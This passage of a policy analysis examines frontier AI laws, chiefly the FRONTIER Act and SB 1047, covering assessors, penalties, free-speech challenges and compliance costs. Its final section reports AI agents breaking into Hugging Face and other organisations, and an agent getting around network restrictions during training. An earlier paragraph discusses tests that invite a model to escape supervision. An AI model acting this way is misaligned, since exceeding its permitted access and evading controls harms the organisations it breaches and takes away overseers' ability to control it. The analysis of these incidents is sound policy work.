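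The bill also lets assessors subcontract specialised work, so a firm without biologists could bring some in while remaining responsible for the result. Every year the Government Accountability Office would report on how many assessors exist, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps new ones out. The office would identify any shortage but could only recommend remedies.

Security clearances are a harder problem. The licensing clauses cover technical qualifications but don't mention clearances. An assessor without a clearance could judge Marlow's account checks well, but not whether its model fills a gap in a hostile state's weapons programme. Government testing has a clear advantage there, which suggests dividing the work between government testers and licensed assessors.

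### Auditors paid by the companies they check

In December, Doug Fiefia said that Utah legislators were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors, according to Keith. The FRONTIER Act would have developers choose and pay their own compliance auditors, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and developers could not make payment depend on the result. Adequacy assessors would face stricter rules. They would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and report where their money comes from.

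These rules don't prevent Marlow from choosing the most lenient assessor or replacing a strict one after a bad report. An assessor with two clients that pay it equally would lose half its income if one left, so it might soften its findings even without being offered a bribe.

The bill's main protection against this is the threat that an assessor will lose its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the assessor verified fall short of the standard, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. An assessor therefore has good reason to record Marlow's weak account checks even if Marlow would prefer it not to. The threat matters more because the bill makes assessors immune from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster. But if only two or three assessors exist, an Under Secretary may hesitate to close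 one down.

There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors affects how truthfully they report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

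An AI assessment is harder to check than a reading from a chimney, so the result may not fully carry over. But Congress could copy the central fund fairly easily. The bill already requires large developers to pay fees for its register, and it could require assessment fees in the same way and let the Under Secretary assign the assessor.

Independent checks are of limited use without agreement on what to measure. Matt Schruers, head of a technology industry association, argued on the same panel as Fiefia that legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. This is a fair demand for compliance audits, which developers could standardise fairly soon, but waiting for an agreed standard for adequacy assessments could postpone the duty for years.

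### Leaks

Every outsider with access to a developer's secrets is one more person a spy could bribe or hack. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer restrict what compliance auditors copy or write down. But restrictions on adequacy assessors must be narrowly tailored, and assessors must describe in their reports any serious limit on their access. This seems about right, because an assessor who can't keep notes would struggle to defend a finding that Marlow disputed.

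The reports may be easier to steal than the model. An assessment that describes exactly how Marlow's filters fail would be useful to an attacker. The bill exempts assessments held by the Under Secretary from the federal freedom of information law, but the exemption does not cover copies held by states.

State attorneys general can opt in to receive assessment reports, but the bill is inconsistent about which version they would get. One clause provides for redacted copies, while another refers to the reports themselves. A safer bill would send states only the redacted version unless they needed more for a particular case, and would protect their copies too.

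### Whether the rules favour incumbents

Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act and that Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas for outside assessment. Critics suspect that large companies support such rules because smaller rivals would struggle to follow them. In a September paper, CDT warns of "regulatory moats" and of capture, in which the companies come to control the people meant to check them.

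The cost of audits is a weak basis for this suspicion. Suppose a compliance audit costs $2 million a year. A company that only just qualifies as large under the bill must spend about $333 million a year on AI, so the audit would add only 0.6% to that spending, though it would take 12% of the company's annual revenue of about $17 million. The bill also puts its heaviest duties on the companies with the most revenue, including OpenAI.

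A shortage of licensed assessors could protect established companies from new competitors. Once the duty to hire an assessor is in force, a company that grows past the threshold for very large developers has 90 days to comply. If established companies have already booked every licensed assessor, the newcomer would break the law through no fault of its own. Under the bill, assessor capacity is considered only when the first licence is issued. Congress could fix this by pausing the deadline for a developer that can show that no assessor would take it on.

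Incumbents could also influence what assessors look for. If the Under Secretary treated OpenAI's safety case procedures as the standard for everyone, a rival with a different but equally safe design might have to follow them. Requiring assessors to be independent of the industry reduces this risk but also rules out some of the people who know most about how frontier models work. CDT adds that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk, and so may miss harms to civil rights.

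The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, including smaller companies, AP reports. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, argues that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. AVERI's rule would cover the start-up without revenue in the earlier examples, which the FRONTIER Act would leave unaudited. A $2 million audit would add less than 0.2% to the $1.2 billion the start-up spends each year. A university consortium that trained a frontier model on a publicly funded supercomputer might find the same cost much harder to meet, and would have a better claim to a subsidised audit.

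## Penalties, and whether the laws make science a crime

The laws penalize developers that ignore the duties described so far, and critics say these penalties make AI research a crime. That is mostly untrue of the laws now in force, which fine companies for missing or false reports and don't imprison anyone for training a model. The accusation dates mainly from the fight over SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and it was partly true of that bill's early text.

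### How SB 1047 changed

The April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have restricted research. Before training a very large model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. If it could, it had to file its reasons with a new state agency "under penalty of perjury". If it couldn't, it had to take specified precautions before training. It could not train the model while there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, would use the model's dangerous abilities to cause a disaster. Breaking that rule would have led to a civil penalty, not prison, but the state would still have been punishing a company for starting an experiment.

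By July, the California bill no longer barred developers from starting to train a model, but it did bar the commercial use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It still required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company had met its safety duties. These duties included having a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against producing such a model. Under the bill, this phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

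Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, objected that even leading researchers don't know what harms a model might cause. He asked in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* how a team could then describe those harms under penalty of perjury, which could lead to fines and "even jail time". Y Combinator, a start-up investor, wrote that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

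Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, called that claim categorically false. He wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that perjury requires a knowing lie, so a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) supports him on the law. California prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false, and they seldom bring such cases because intent is hard to prove.

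The officer could also admit uncertainty in the certificate. The officer had to describe the harms that the model might cause and the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them. An officer who did not know how well the company's filters would resist a determined attacker could truthfully say so.

Ng's worry still had some basis. Suppose Marlow's chief technology officer certifies in August that the company has taken appropriate precautions with Marlow 3. Investigators later find that an engineer had warned her that one person could open ten accounts, and that she had replied, "I know. We'll fix it after the launch." A prosecutor could argue that she knew the certificate was false. She could reply that she thought the precautions were appropriate anyway, and because "appropriate" is so vague, a jury would probably have to acquit her. She would still have gone through the investigation,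 and Brookings notes that some critics feared an ambitious prosecutor for this reason.

Other versions of the charge were weaker. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned that a developer might face a perjury investigation after a criminal used its model to write a phishing email. But the bill covered mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and similarly serious harms, and perjury would still have required an officer to lie about them.

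*California Senate Passes SB 1047*, a post in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, objected that the new agency could write the jury instructions for perjury trials. Under the bill's July version, the agency could only propose instructions, and California's Judicial Council could reject them.

Wiener's letter also contained a mistake. He assured investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The July text, dated two days later, allowed a civil penalty even if no harm occurred. For a first violation, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, rising to up to 30% for later violations. For the $167 million training run in the earlier example, the maximums would be about $17 million and $50 million.

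In mid-August Wiener removed the perjury clause (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Fortune (2024) described the change as replacing a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one. Under the version the California Legislature passed, the same officer would have signed a "statement of compliance", and the penalty based on training costs would have required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings slightly overstates this limit when it describes the attorney general as unable to sue before that point, because the condition applied to that penalty and not to injunctions. The final text also exempted training and reasonable evaluation from its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

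From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* accepted that the threat of jail had gone, but complained that the bill still punished AI research with fines big enough to bankrupt any individual or small company. Few individuals or small companies could have been liable as developers, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune.

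Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after the perjury clause had been removed. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objects that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. It also warns that the bill could curtail innovation, and faults it for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a high-risk setting. These objections don't concern criminal penalties, so the veto is poor evidence that the final bill made science a crime.

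### What each law punishes

A government could punish a developer for doing research, for failing to file a document, for filing a false one, or for defying an order to stop. Only a penalty for the research itself would fully fit the critics' description of the laws as making science a crime. The table lists the penalties in the main laws and bills, excluding general criminal law.

| Law or bill | What it punishes | Maximum civil penalty | Criminal penalty |
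|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 version | Breach of a safety duty; a false certificate | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | Perjury, up to 4 years in prison |
| SB 1047, as passed and vetoed | Breach that causes harm or an imminent threat | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | None |
| California SB 53 | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents, failure to follow one's own framework | $1 million per violation | None |
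| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Similar failures | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | To be taken from Public Act 104-0538 | To be taken from the Act | To be taken from the Act |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breach of duties, misleading information, refusal of access, ignoring a corrective measure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
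| South Korea AI Basic Act | Chiefly, ignoring a corrective order | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None for these duties |
| FRONTIER Act, reports, audits and assessments | Missing or false reports, no auditor or assessor | $1 million per violation per day | None |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | Working without a current disclosure statement | $10,000 per day | None |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Breach of an order | $10 million per violation per day | If wilful, up to $1 million and 10 years in prison |

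Marlow's revenue is nearly $7 billion a year, so the EU could fine it about $200 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation. SB 53 originally set that maximum at $10 million, but legislators lowered it as part of a larger set of concessions listed in a California State Assembly analysis. The bill's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the start-up without revenue faces no fine under that clause if it fails to publish the transparency report California requires.

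None of the laws in force in the EU, South Korea, California or New York punishes a company simply for training a model. The FRONTIER Act's registration rule comes closer, because Marlow could owe $10,000 for each day it did research without a current disclosure statement. The penalty is like a fine for driving an unregistered car, since Marlow could continue the same research as soon as it filed the statement.

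The U.S. House of Representatives bill is unclear about the penalty for failing to register. Section 4 sets the fine at $10,000, but the bill also sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for any violation of section 4. Courts usually prefer the more specific rule, so the $10,000 fine is more likely to apply, but the sponsors should clarify which penalty they intend.

Failure to file is a civil matter in all of these texts except possibly the Illinois act, and the duty falls on the company, not its researchers. Suppose Marlow's lawyers decide in good faith that the September login was not a "loss of control" and file no notice, and a court disagrees. If 90 days have passed since the deadline, Marlow could still owe up to $90 million. The bill excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to file a notice that the developer reasonably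 thought unnecessary.

### Lying to the government

A false report can already be a crime under laws that have nothing to do with AI. Lying knowingly and wilfully about something material in a matter before a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison under Section 1001 of the federal criminal code. That would cover an officer who told the Commerce Department that a test had never happened when she knew it had. Anyone who falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. New York also has a crime called offering a false instrument for filing.

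Removing a perjury clause from an AI law therefore changes less than either side in the SB 1047 dispute implied. Brookings also doubts that the clause made much difference, because prosecutors rarely win perjury cases. Unlike general law, though, the clause made one named officer sign, which gave that person a strong reason to ask questions first. A legislator who wants the same care without the word "perjury" could keep the signature and rely on existing law for the punishment, which is nearly what the final SB 1047 did.

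The general laws apply less broadly to published reports. A statement on Marlow's website is not obviously a statement to an agency, so section 1001 might not apply to a transparency report unless Marlow also sent it to the Under Secretary.

### Defying an emergency order

The criminal clause in the FRONTIER Act covers only breaches of emergency orders. It applies to a "person", which includes an individual engineer or executive, and to anyone who wilfully directs or induces a breach. An engineer who knowingly restarted training of Marlow 4 after the Secretary of Commerce suspended it could face up to ten years in prison for what had been ordinary research before the suspension.

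In that case the critics have a point, because a kind of research would be a crime while the order lasted. But the crime would be disobeying a specific order, and a researcher who did not know about the order could hardly have breached it wilfully. Legal systems commonly punish people who defy official orders, such as an owner who reopens a building that inspectors have closed.

The bill is harsher in how it limits the defence. Nobody could challenge the validity of a final order in enforcement proceedings, and that rule appears to cover criminal cases. The engineer could go to prison for breaching an order that the Secretary should never have issued, unless Marlow or somebody else had already persuaded the federal court in Washington to set it aside. Congress used a similar scheme for wartime price controls, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1944 in *Yakus v. United States*. The scheme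 is harder to justify in a peacetime law with ten-year sentences. Congress could let individual defendants contest the order without weakening its immediate effect.

The same section would also protect developers, because it would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could stop a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Marlow could sue over an informal ban or threat made for the same reason through another agency.

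### Proposals that would forbid research

Some politicians do want to ban some AI research. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. They had not introduced it by mid-September. Their summary defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities, or is capable enough to dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

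Under such a ban, Marlow could not make its project lawful by keeping better records or presenting a better safety case. The definition would also make the ban's scope unclear. Existing models exceed most people at some mental tasks and fail at others, and the summary doesn't specify how many tasks a system must master to be covered. Marlow might start a lawful training run and find in its third month that the model now met the definition, so the bill would need to specify whether a company that stopped at that point had broken the law.

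Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has reportedly prepared a bill with criminal penalties for company employees. How far it would make science a crime would depend on which acts it punished. Jailing an engineer for training a forbidden model would punish research, but jailing an executive for hiding an incident would only punish concealment.

A research ban is not wrong merely because it makes research a crime. American law makes it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, and in 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a woman. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could argue that it is at least as dangerous. They would have to defend that claim, whereas supporters of incident reports and audits would not.

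### How vague duties stop lawful work

A law can discourage research that it doesn't forbid. Suppose a team at Marlow wants to try a new training method that might make its models more honest, and expects the work to be worth $200,000 to the company. Marlow's lawyers think there is a 5% chance that a court would later find a breach of the safety framework, which would cost $10 million in penalties and legal fees. The expected cost is $500,000, so Marlow cancels the project, even though it was probably lawful.

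Criminal penalties make people more cautious still. A company's shareholders share the cost of a fine, but the executive who signs bears the whole risk of prison, while most of the benefit of the research goes to the company and the public. Ng predicted that some developers would respond to SB 1047 by not releasing their most advanced products. He also feared that a jury might judge today's precautions by the standards of several years later. OpenAI's complaint at the time was milder: according to a *New York Times* report carried by NZ Herald, a spokesperson thought the bill could slow innovation by creating legal uncertainty. OpenAI now supports the FRONTIER Act.

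Supporters of SB 1047 replied that the uncertainty already existed. Anyone harmed by a model can sue its developer for carelessness under ordinary injury law, even without an AI statute. Brookings argues that the bill largely spelled out what reasonable care meant for frontier developers, which might have made the law clearer. This answers much of Ng's point about juries, but not his point about personal criminal risk.

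The critics were right that part of SB 1047 was badly drafted. The bill required developers to be able to shut down a model, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that nobody can shut down a model that others have downloaded. Wiener wrote in July that the duty did not apply once a model had left the developer's possession, but the July text defined a full shutdown to include "a covered model", without limiting this to models the developer controlled. Legislators added that limit in the final amendments, but an open-model developer who read the earlier text literally had good reason to hesitate.

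The FRONTIER Act creates a similar problem for safety researchers. Its exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception does not cover loss of control. Suppose Marlow's safety team builds a sealed network and encourages a model to escape supervision so that the team can learn how to prevent such escapes. If the model succeeds, Marlow has arguably lost control of it and must notify the Under Secretary within 72 hours. A cautious company might run fewer of these tests, though they are among the most useful. The Act's sponsors could fix this by extending the exclusion to any contained test meant to produce the behaviour.

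Officials could also publish examples of events that do and don't have to be reported, answer a developer's question before it acts, and give first offenders time to correct a late filing before any fine begins. A good-faith exception for disputed notices would help if it required developers to record their reasons at the time, so that they couldn't invent them later.

### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

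The clearest example of safety paperwork leading to criminal charges is the case of Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory, and the FBI began a large investigation. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it and said agents had misled him into signing. Prosecutors eventually charged him with 69 counts, many of them unrelated to the missing vials.

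In December 2003 a jury convicted him on 47 counts and acquitted him on 22, including the charges that he had lied to the FBI about the vials and smuggled plague samples into the United States. Three of the convictions concerned a package of plague samples he sent to Tanzania without the required export licence or proper labelling. The other 44 were for fraud and theft over payments for clinical trials, which prosecutors said he had diverted from the university. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

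Critics of safety rules can fairly cite the three Tanzania counts. Butler was sending samples to scientific colleagues, nobody was hurt, and he was convicted partly because of a missing licence and a poor label. But a historian who took the same payments could have faced charges similar to Butler's financial counts, so the case doesn't show that plague research was a crime or that safety rules alone sent him to prison.

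Butler's case does show how dangerous an incident report can be to the person who makes it. His report about the vials brought in investigators, who then examined his shipments and finances. A researcher who saw this happen might well delay reporting missing vials to search for them again. The same could happen at an AI company if a notice about one runaway agent led prosecutors to read years of internal messages. Moran's bill would reduce the danger by limiting the use of reports as evidence, but prosecutors could still use a report to find other evidence.

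The AI laws also differ from the rules applied to Butler in who is liable. Butler had personal duties when he shipped a pathogen, but the reporting duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act fall on developers, so an engineer who forgot to record a test would not be personally liable under them.

### Whether a state may compel the reports

Some developers object to reporting laws on free speech grounds. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, but courts give the government more room to compel commercial speech. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertisements, it has generally been able to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

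xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought the most direct test. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, California's law on publishing documentation about training data. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, but found that xAI had spoken too abstractly about its own. That was a preliminary decision, not a final ruling that AB 2013 is constitutional, and a developer should check for later rulings before relying on it.

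A win for California would not settle whether the frontier laws would survive a challenge, because AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose facts, while SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they judge catastrophic risk. Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, could help a challenger. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a law that required online businesses to assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought both laws made companies give opinions on contested subjects.

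Marlow could say the same about a published assessment of whether its model might help to make a weapon. California could reply that the assessment concerns a product's physical safety, not which opinions people may see, and that SB 53 lets the developer decide what its framework says. The state seems to have the better argument, but a court could reasonably disagree about the risk assessments. The objection is weaker against disclosing facts such as a release date or a list of supported languages. It is weaker still against a confidential incident notice, which resembles the accident reports that airlines and drug makers have long had to file.

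If a court struck down the duty to publish assessments, legislators could require developers to send them to a regulator in confidence. The public would lose most of what it now learns from transparency reports, but officials could still compare the assessments with the test records.

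## Measuring the cost and delay to AI developers

Even if courts uphold the reporting duties, developers must pay to comply, and critics expect research to suffer. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records the complaint that premature safeguards "could stifle innovation". A reporting duty could do this by using staff time or money, delaying the release of finished models, discouraging researchers from studying sensitive topics, or leading companies to publish and share less.

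| Possible effect | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Hours spent on compliance, compared with hours spent on the same work before the law | Developers would do much of the safety work anyway |
| Money | Audit fees, legal fees and computing for extra tests | Companies seldom publish these costs |
| Waiting before release | Days between a model being ready and its release | The developer decides what "ready" means |
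| Avoided topics | Projects that lawyers stop or change; anonymous surveys of researchers | A project that nobody proposes leaves no record |
| Less publication and sharing | Papers, shared tests, open models and details in system cards, before and after the law | Companies also hide results from competitors |

All of these measurements need a baseline of what the developer would have done without the law. If 20 people at Marlow do work that the law requires, but 12 of them would have done it anyway, the law adds the work of eight people. An estimate that counts all 20 measures the cost of safety work in general, including work the law didn't cause.

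A good study would compare developers just above a legal threshold, such as California's $500 million revenue line, with developers just below it. But with perhaps ten companies at the frontier, one company's bad year could account for the whole difference between the two groups. Some companies might also stay below the threshold on purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that high compliance costs give firms a reason to avoid as much of the EU's AI Act as they can while still obeying its letter. In the United States, a cluster of models trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations would be one sign of such avoidance.

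### Official estimates

The US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalised it. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, without showing how it reached that number. Officials thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would need 333 hours a year, or about two months of one person's time. At $250 an hour, the whole industry would have spent $1.25 million a year.

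The work would have been mostly correspondence. Each quarter, a company would have emailed the department about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any very large computing cluster, that it planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. A company that used each period once, in full, would have spent 51 days of a 91-day quarter answering officials. It could have kept training throughout, because the rule did not require approval.

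The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, cited the 5,000 hours when it objected to quarterly filing and asked for annual reports instead. Annual reports would mean less work, but if they were due each January, officials might not learn of a training run planned in February and finished in June until more than six months after it ended.

ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) warned that the rule could burden open-source projects disproportionately. ITIF is a think tank whose donors include technology companies, so it is not neutral either, but it identified a real difficulty. Developers would have to report who owned and possessed a model's parameters, and a developer that lets anyone download them cannot know who has a copy.

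California's legislature estimated the cost of SB 53 to the state, but not to developers. In August 2025 the Assembly's appropriations committee reported that the state Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. That estimate was based on a version of the bill in which the department received incident reports, a job the final law gives to the Office of Emergency Services.

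A stricter proposal could cost developers more. In January 2026 California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative that would create a commission with the power to certify frontier companies each year and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in their models' abilities. The office expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies would cover by paying up to 0.5% of their Californian revenue or, in some cases, a charge based on their research spending in the state. If a fifth of Marlow's revenue came from California, 0.5% would be nearly $7 million a year. The office wrote that companies might change their research plans in response, but that this was uncertain.

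There seems to be no official estimate of developers' costs under New York's RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York also accepts a system card, so the extra cost should be modest for a company that already complies with California's law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* predicts that the law will demand more of companies' documentation and incident response. A company needs people on call to meet the 72-hour reporting deadline, though it may already employ them to deal with security breaches.

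The cost of following several state laws has become an argument for replacing them. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a Trump order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and names the New York and California laws as possible targets. The cost argument would be stronger if New York and California required different documents.

### The European figure of 17%

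*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* repeats this figure and adds another of up to €400,000 for some systems and models. Neither figure is a good guide to the cost of safety reporting for frontier AI developers.

The 17% comes from 2021 work by Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and a colleague, when the proposed Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. They listed what the proposal required for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and estimated the cost of each task from the hours it would take. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, the total came to about €29,000, or 17%. This was the maximum, for a company that had not already done any of the work. The €400,000 appears to originate in a 2021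 report by the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate, about a smaller company with a high-risk system.

Applying the same percentage to larger developers gives absurd results, because the cost of documents depends more on how many models and incidents a company has to describe than on how much it spends on AI. A company that just meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a large developer spends about $333 million a year on AI, and 17% of that is $57 million. But a training run that uses a thousand times as many chips doesn't take a thousand times as many hours to describe.

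*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* raises a different concern, that people working by hand could not keep complex, constantly changing systems in compliance however much developers spent. It recommends automating the work. Developers can already automate part of it, since testing software can write most of a test record automatically.

### A compliance budget

There is no reliable official figure, so a budget has to start from assumptions. This one assumes that a large developer employs 20 people full-time on its framework, reports, records and incident notices, at $500,000 each a year including salary and overheads. It also assumes $5 million a year for an outside audit, more than the $2 million in the earlier example.

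annual cost = 20 × $500,000 + $5 million = $15 million

The developer would spend $45 million over three years. That is 4.5% of the $1 billion it must have spent on AI development to count as large under the FRONTIER Act, and 0.45% of the $10 billion minimum for a very large developer.

| Assumptions | Cost per year | Share of $1 billion over three years | Share of $10 billion over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
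| 5 staff, $2 million audit | $4.5 million | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 20 staff, $5 million audit | $15 million | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| The same, but the developer would have done half of it anyway | $7.5 million | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| 20 staff, $5 million audit, $10 million of extra computing | $25 million | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| 20 staff, $5 million audit, 15 outside assessors at $500,000 each | $22.5 million | Not required at this tier | 0.68% |
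| 60 staff, $10 million audit | $40 million | 12% | 1.2% |

The number of staff affects the total cost most. Storage adds little, since keeping full checkpoints of one large run in a slow archive costs about $168,000 a year. Computing could add substantially to the cost if the duties lead to more testing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an Anthropic estimate, based on rough labels for a single week, that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. If a company spent $1 billion a year on research computing, raising safety's share from 6% to 7% would cost $10 million, as much as the 20 staff.

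The dollar cost also understates the loss of research staff. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts research staff at a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, a developer spending $333 million a year would employ between 167 and 333 of them. Moving 20 of them into the compliance jobs would take away 6% to 12% of its researchers. The developer could hire lawyers and technical writers for some of the work, but somebody who understands the tests has to explain them.

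Compliance should take a smaller share of spending as AI budgets grow. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a developer's total spending rose that fast while its compliance team stayed the same size, the 4.5% would fall to 1.3% after a year. The team would probably have to grow somewhat, because a company with more money tends to train and release more models.

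The budget is hardest on a developer with little revenue. A company can count as large under the federal bill with sales of just over $50 million in three years, and a $45 million budget would take 90% of that. The company would have to pay from its investors' money, as it already does for computing. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill also counts security and evaluation as development spending, so a company that had spent $980 million could become a large developer by spending another $20 million on protecting and testing its models.

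### What a wait would cost

None of the laws now in force requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A transparency report can still cause a delay if staff only start writing it after testing ends, but they can avoid most of that delay by writing as they test. The failed Senate bill that would have given reviewers access 45 days before release might have delayed a model even after all other work on it was finished.

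Forty-five days is a long time in this industry. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of model capability, the median leading model has kept first place for about 49 days. If only Marlow had to wait 45 days, it could lose most of the time its model would have been the best available. If every developer had to wait, the order would stay roughly the same and customers would get each model 45 days later.

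Whether research slows depends on what Marlow does during the review. Suppose it releases a new flagship model every 180 days and starts on the next one only after a release. A 45-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 225 days, so Marlow would release 20% fewer models a year. If it starts on the next model during the review, and uses the finished one internally to help, it can still release one every 180 days.

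Lost sales would still make a wait much more expensive than paperwork. Marlow earns about $6.7 billion a year. If a new model would raise its sales by 10%, a 45-day wait costs it about $82 million, more than five times the $15 million compliance budget. Some customers would buy later instead of leaving, which reduces the loss. If a law made release depend on assessors' approval, a shortage of assessors could produce a longer wait. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece, imagines nine-month queues and asks whether a new company could meet its obligations "before its capital runs out". That question is sensible for any permit system, though the FRONTIER Act would not create one.

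### Products held back from Europe

Companies have delayed AI products in Europe, but the best-documented cases concern data protection. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received an assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, about two months after opening it to most of the world.

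In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta's difficulty was complying with data protection law when training on European customers' data, not the AI Act. When Meta released Llama 3.2 that September, its licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using the image models but let them use the text-only ones.

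The Bard case shows that a missing document can delay a product when a regulator is ready to object before launch. The Meta case shows that uncertainty about a rule can keep a model out of a market altogether. Neither the missing document nor the uncertainty delayed the research behind the products, because both companies had already built the models and released them elsewhere.

### Progress and pauses in 2026

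California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and a large slowdown might have shown up in the models developers released that year, but none did. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

This is good evidence against the prediction that a disclosure law would quickly halt frontier development, but it can't show whether the law had a smaller effect. If the compliance budget slowed a very large developer in proportion to its cost, the loss would be 0.45% of 14 points, or about 0.06 points a year. That would be too small to detect, since two editions of Epoch's tables differ by 0.4 points on the score of a single older model.

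Developers were also spending more on computing, which could have hidden a loss elsewhere. Many of them already published safety frameworks and system cards, so SB 53 may have required little new work. Before the law applied, developers had already planned or begun some of the models released in 2026. The index measures what models can do after release, so it would miss an abandoned project on making models more honest.

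The largest known interruptions followed safety incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

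In September an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The company then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

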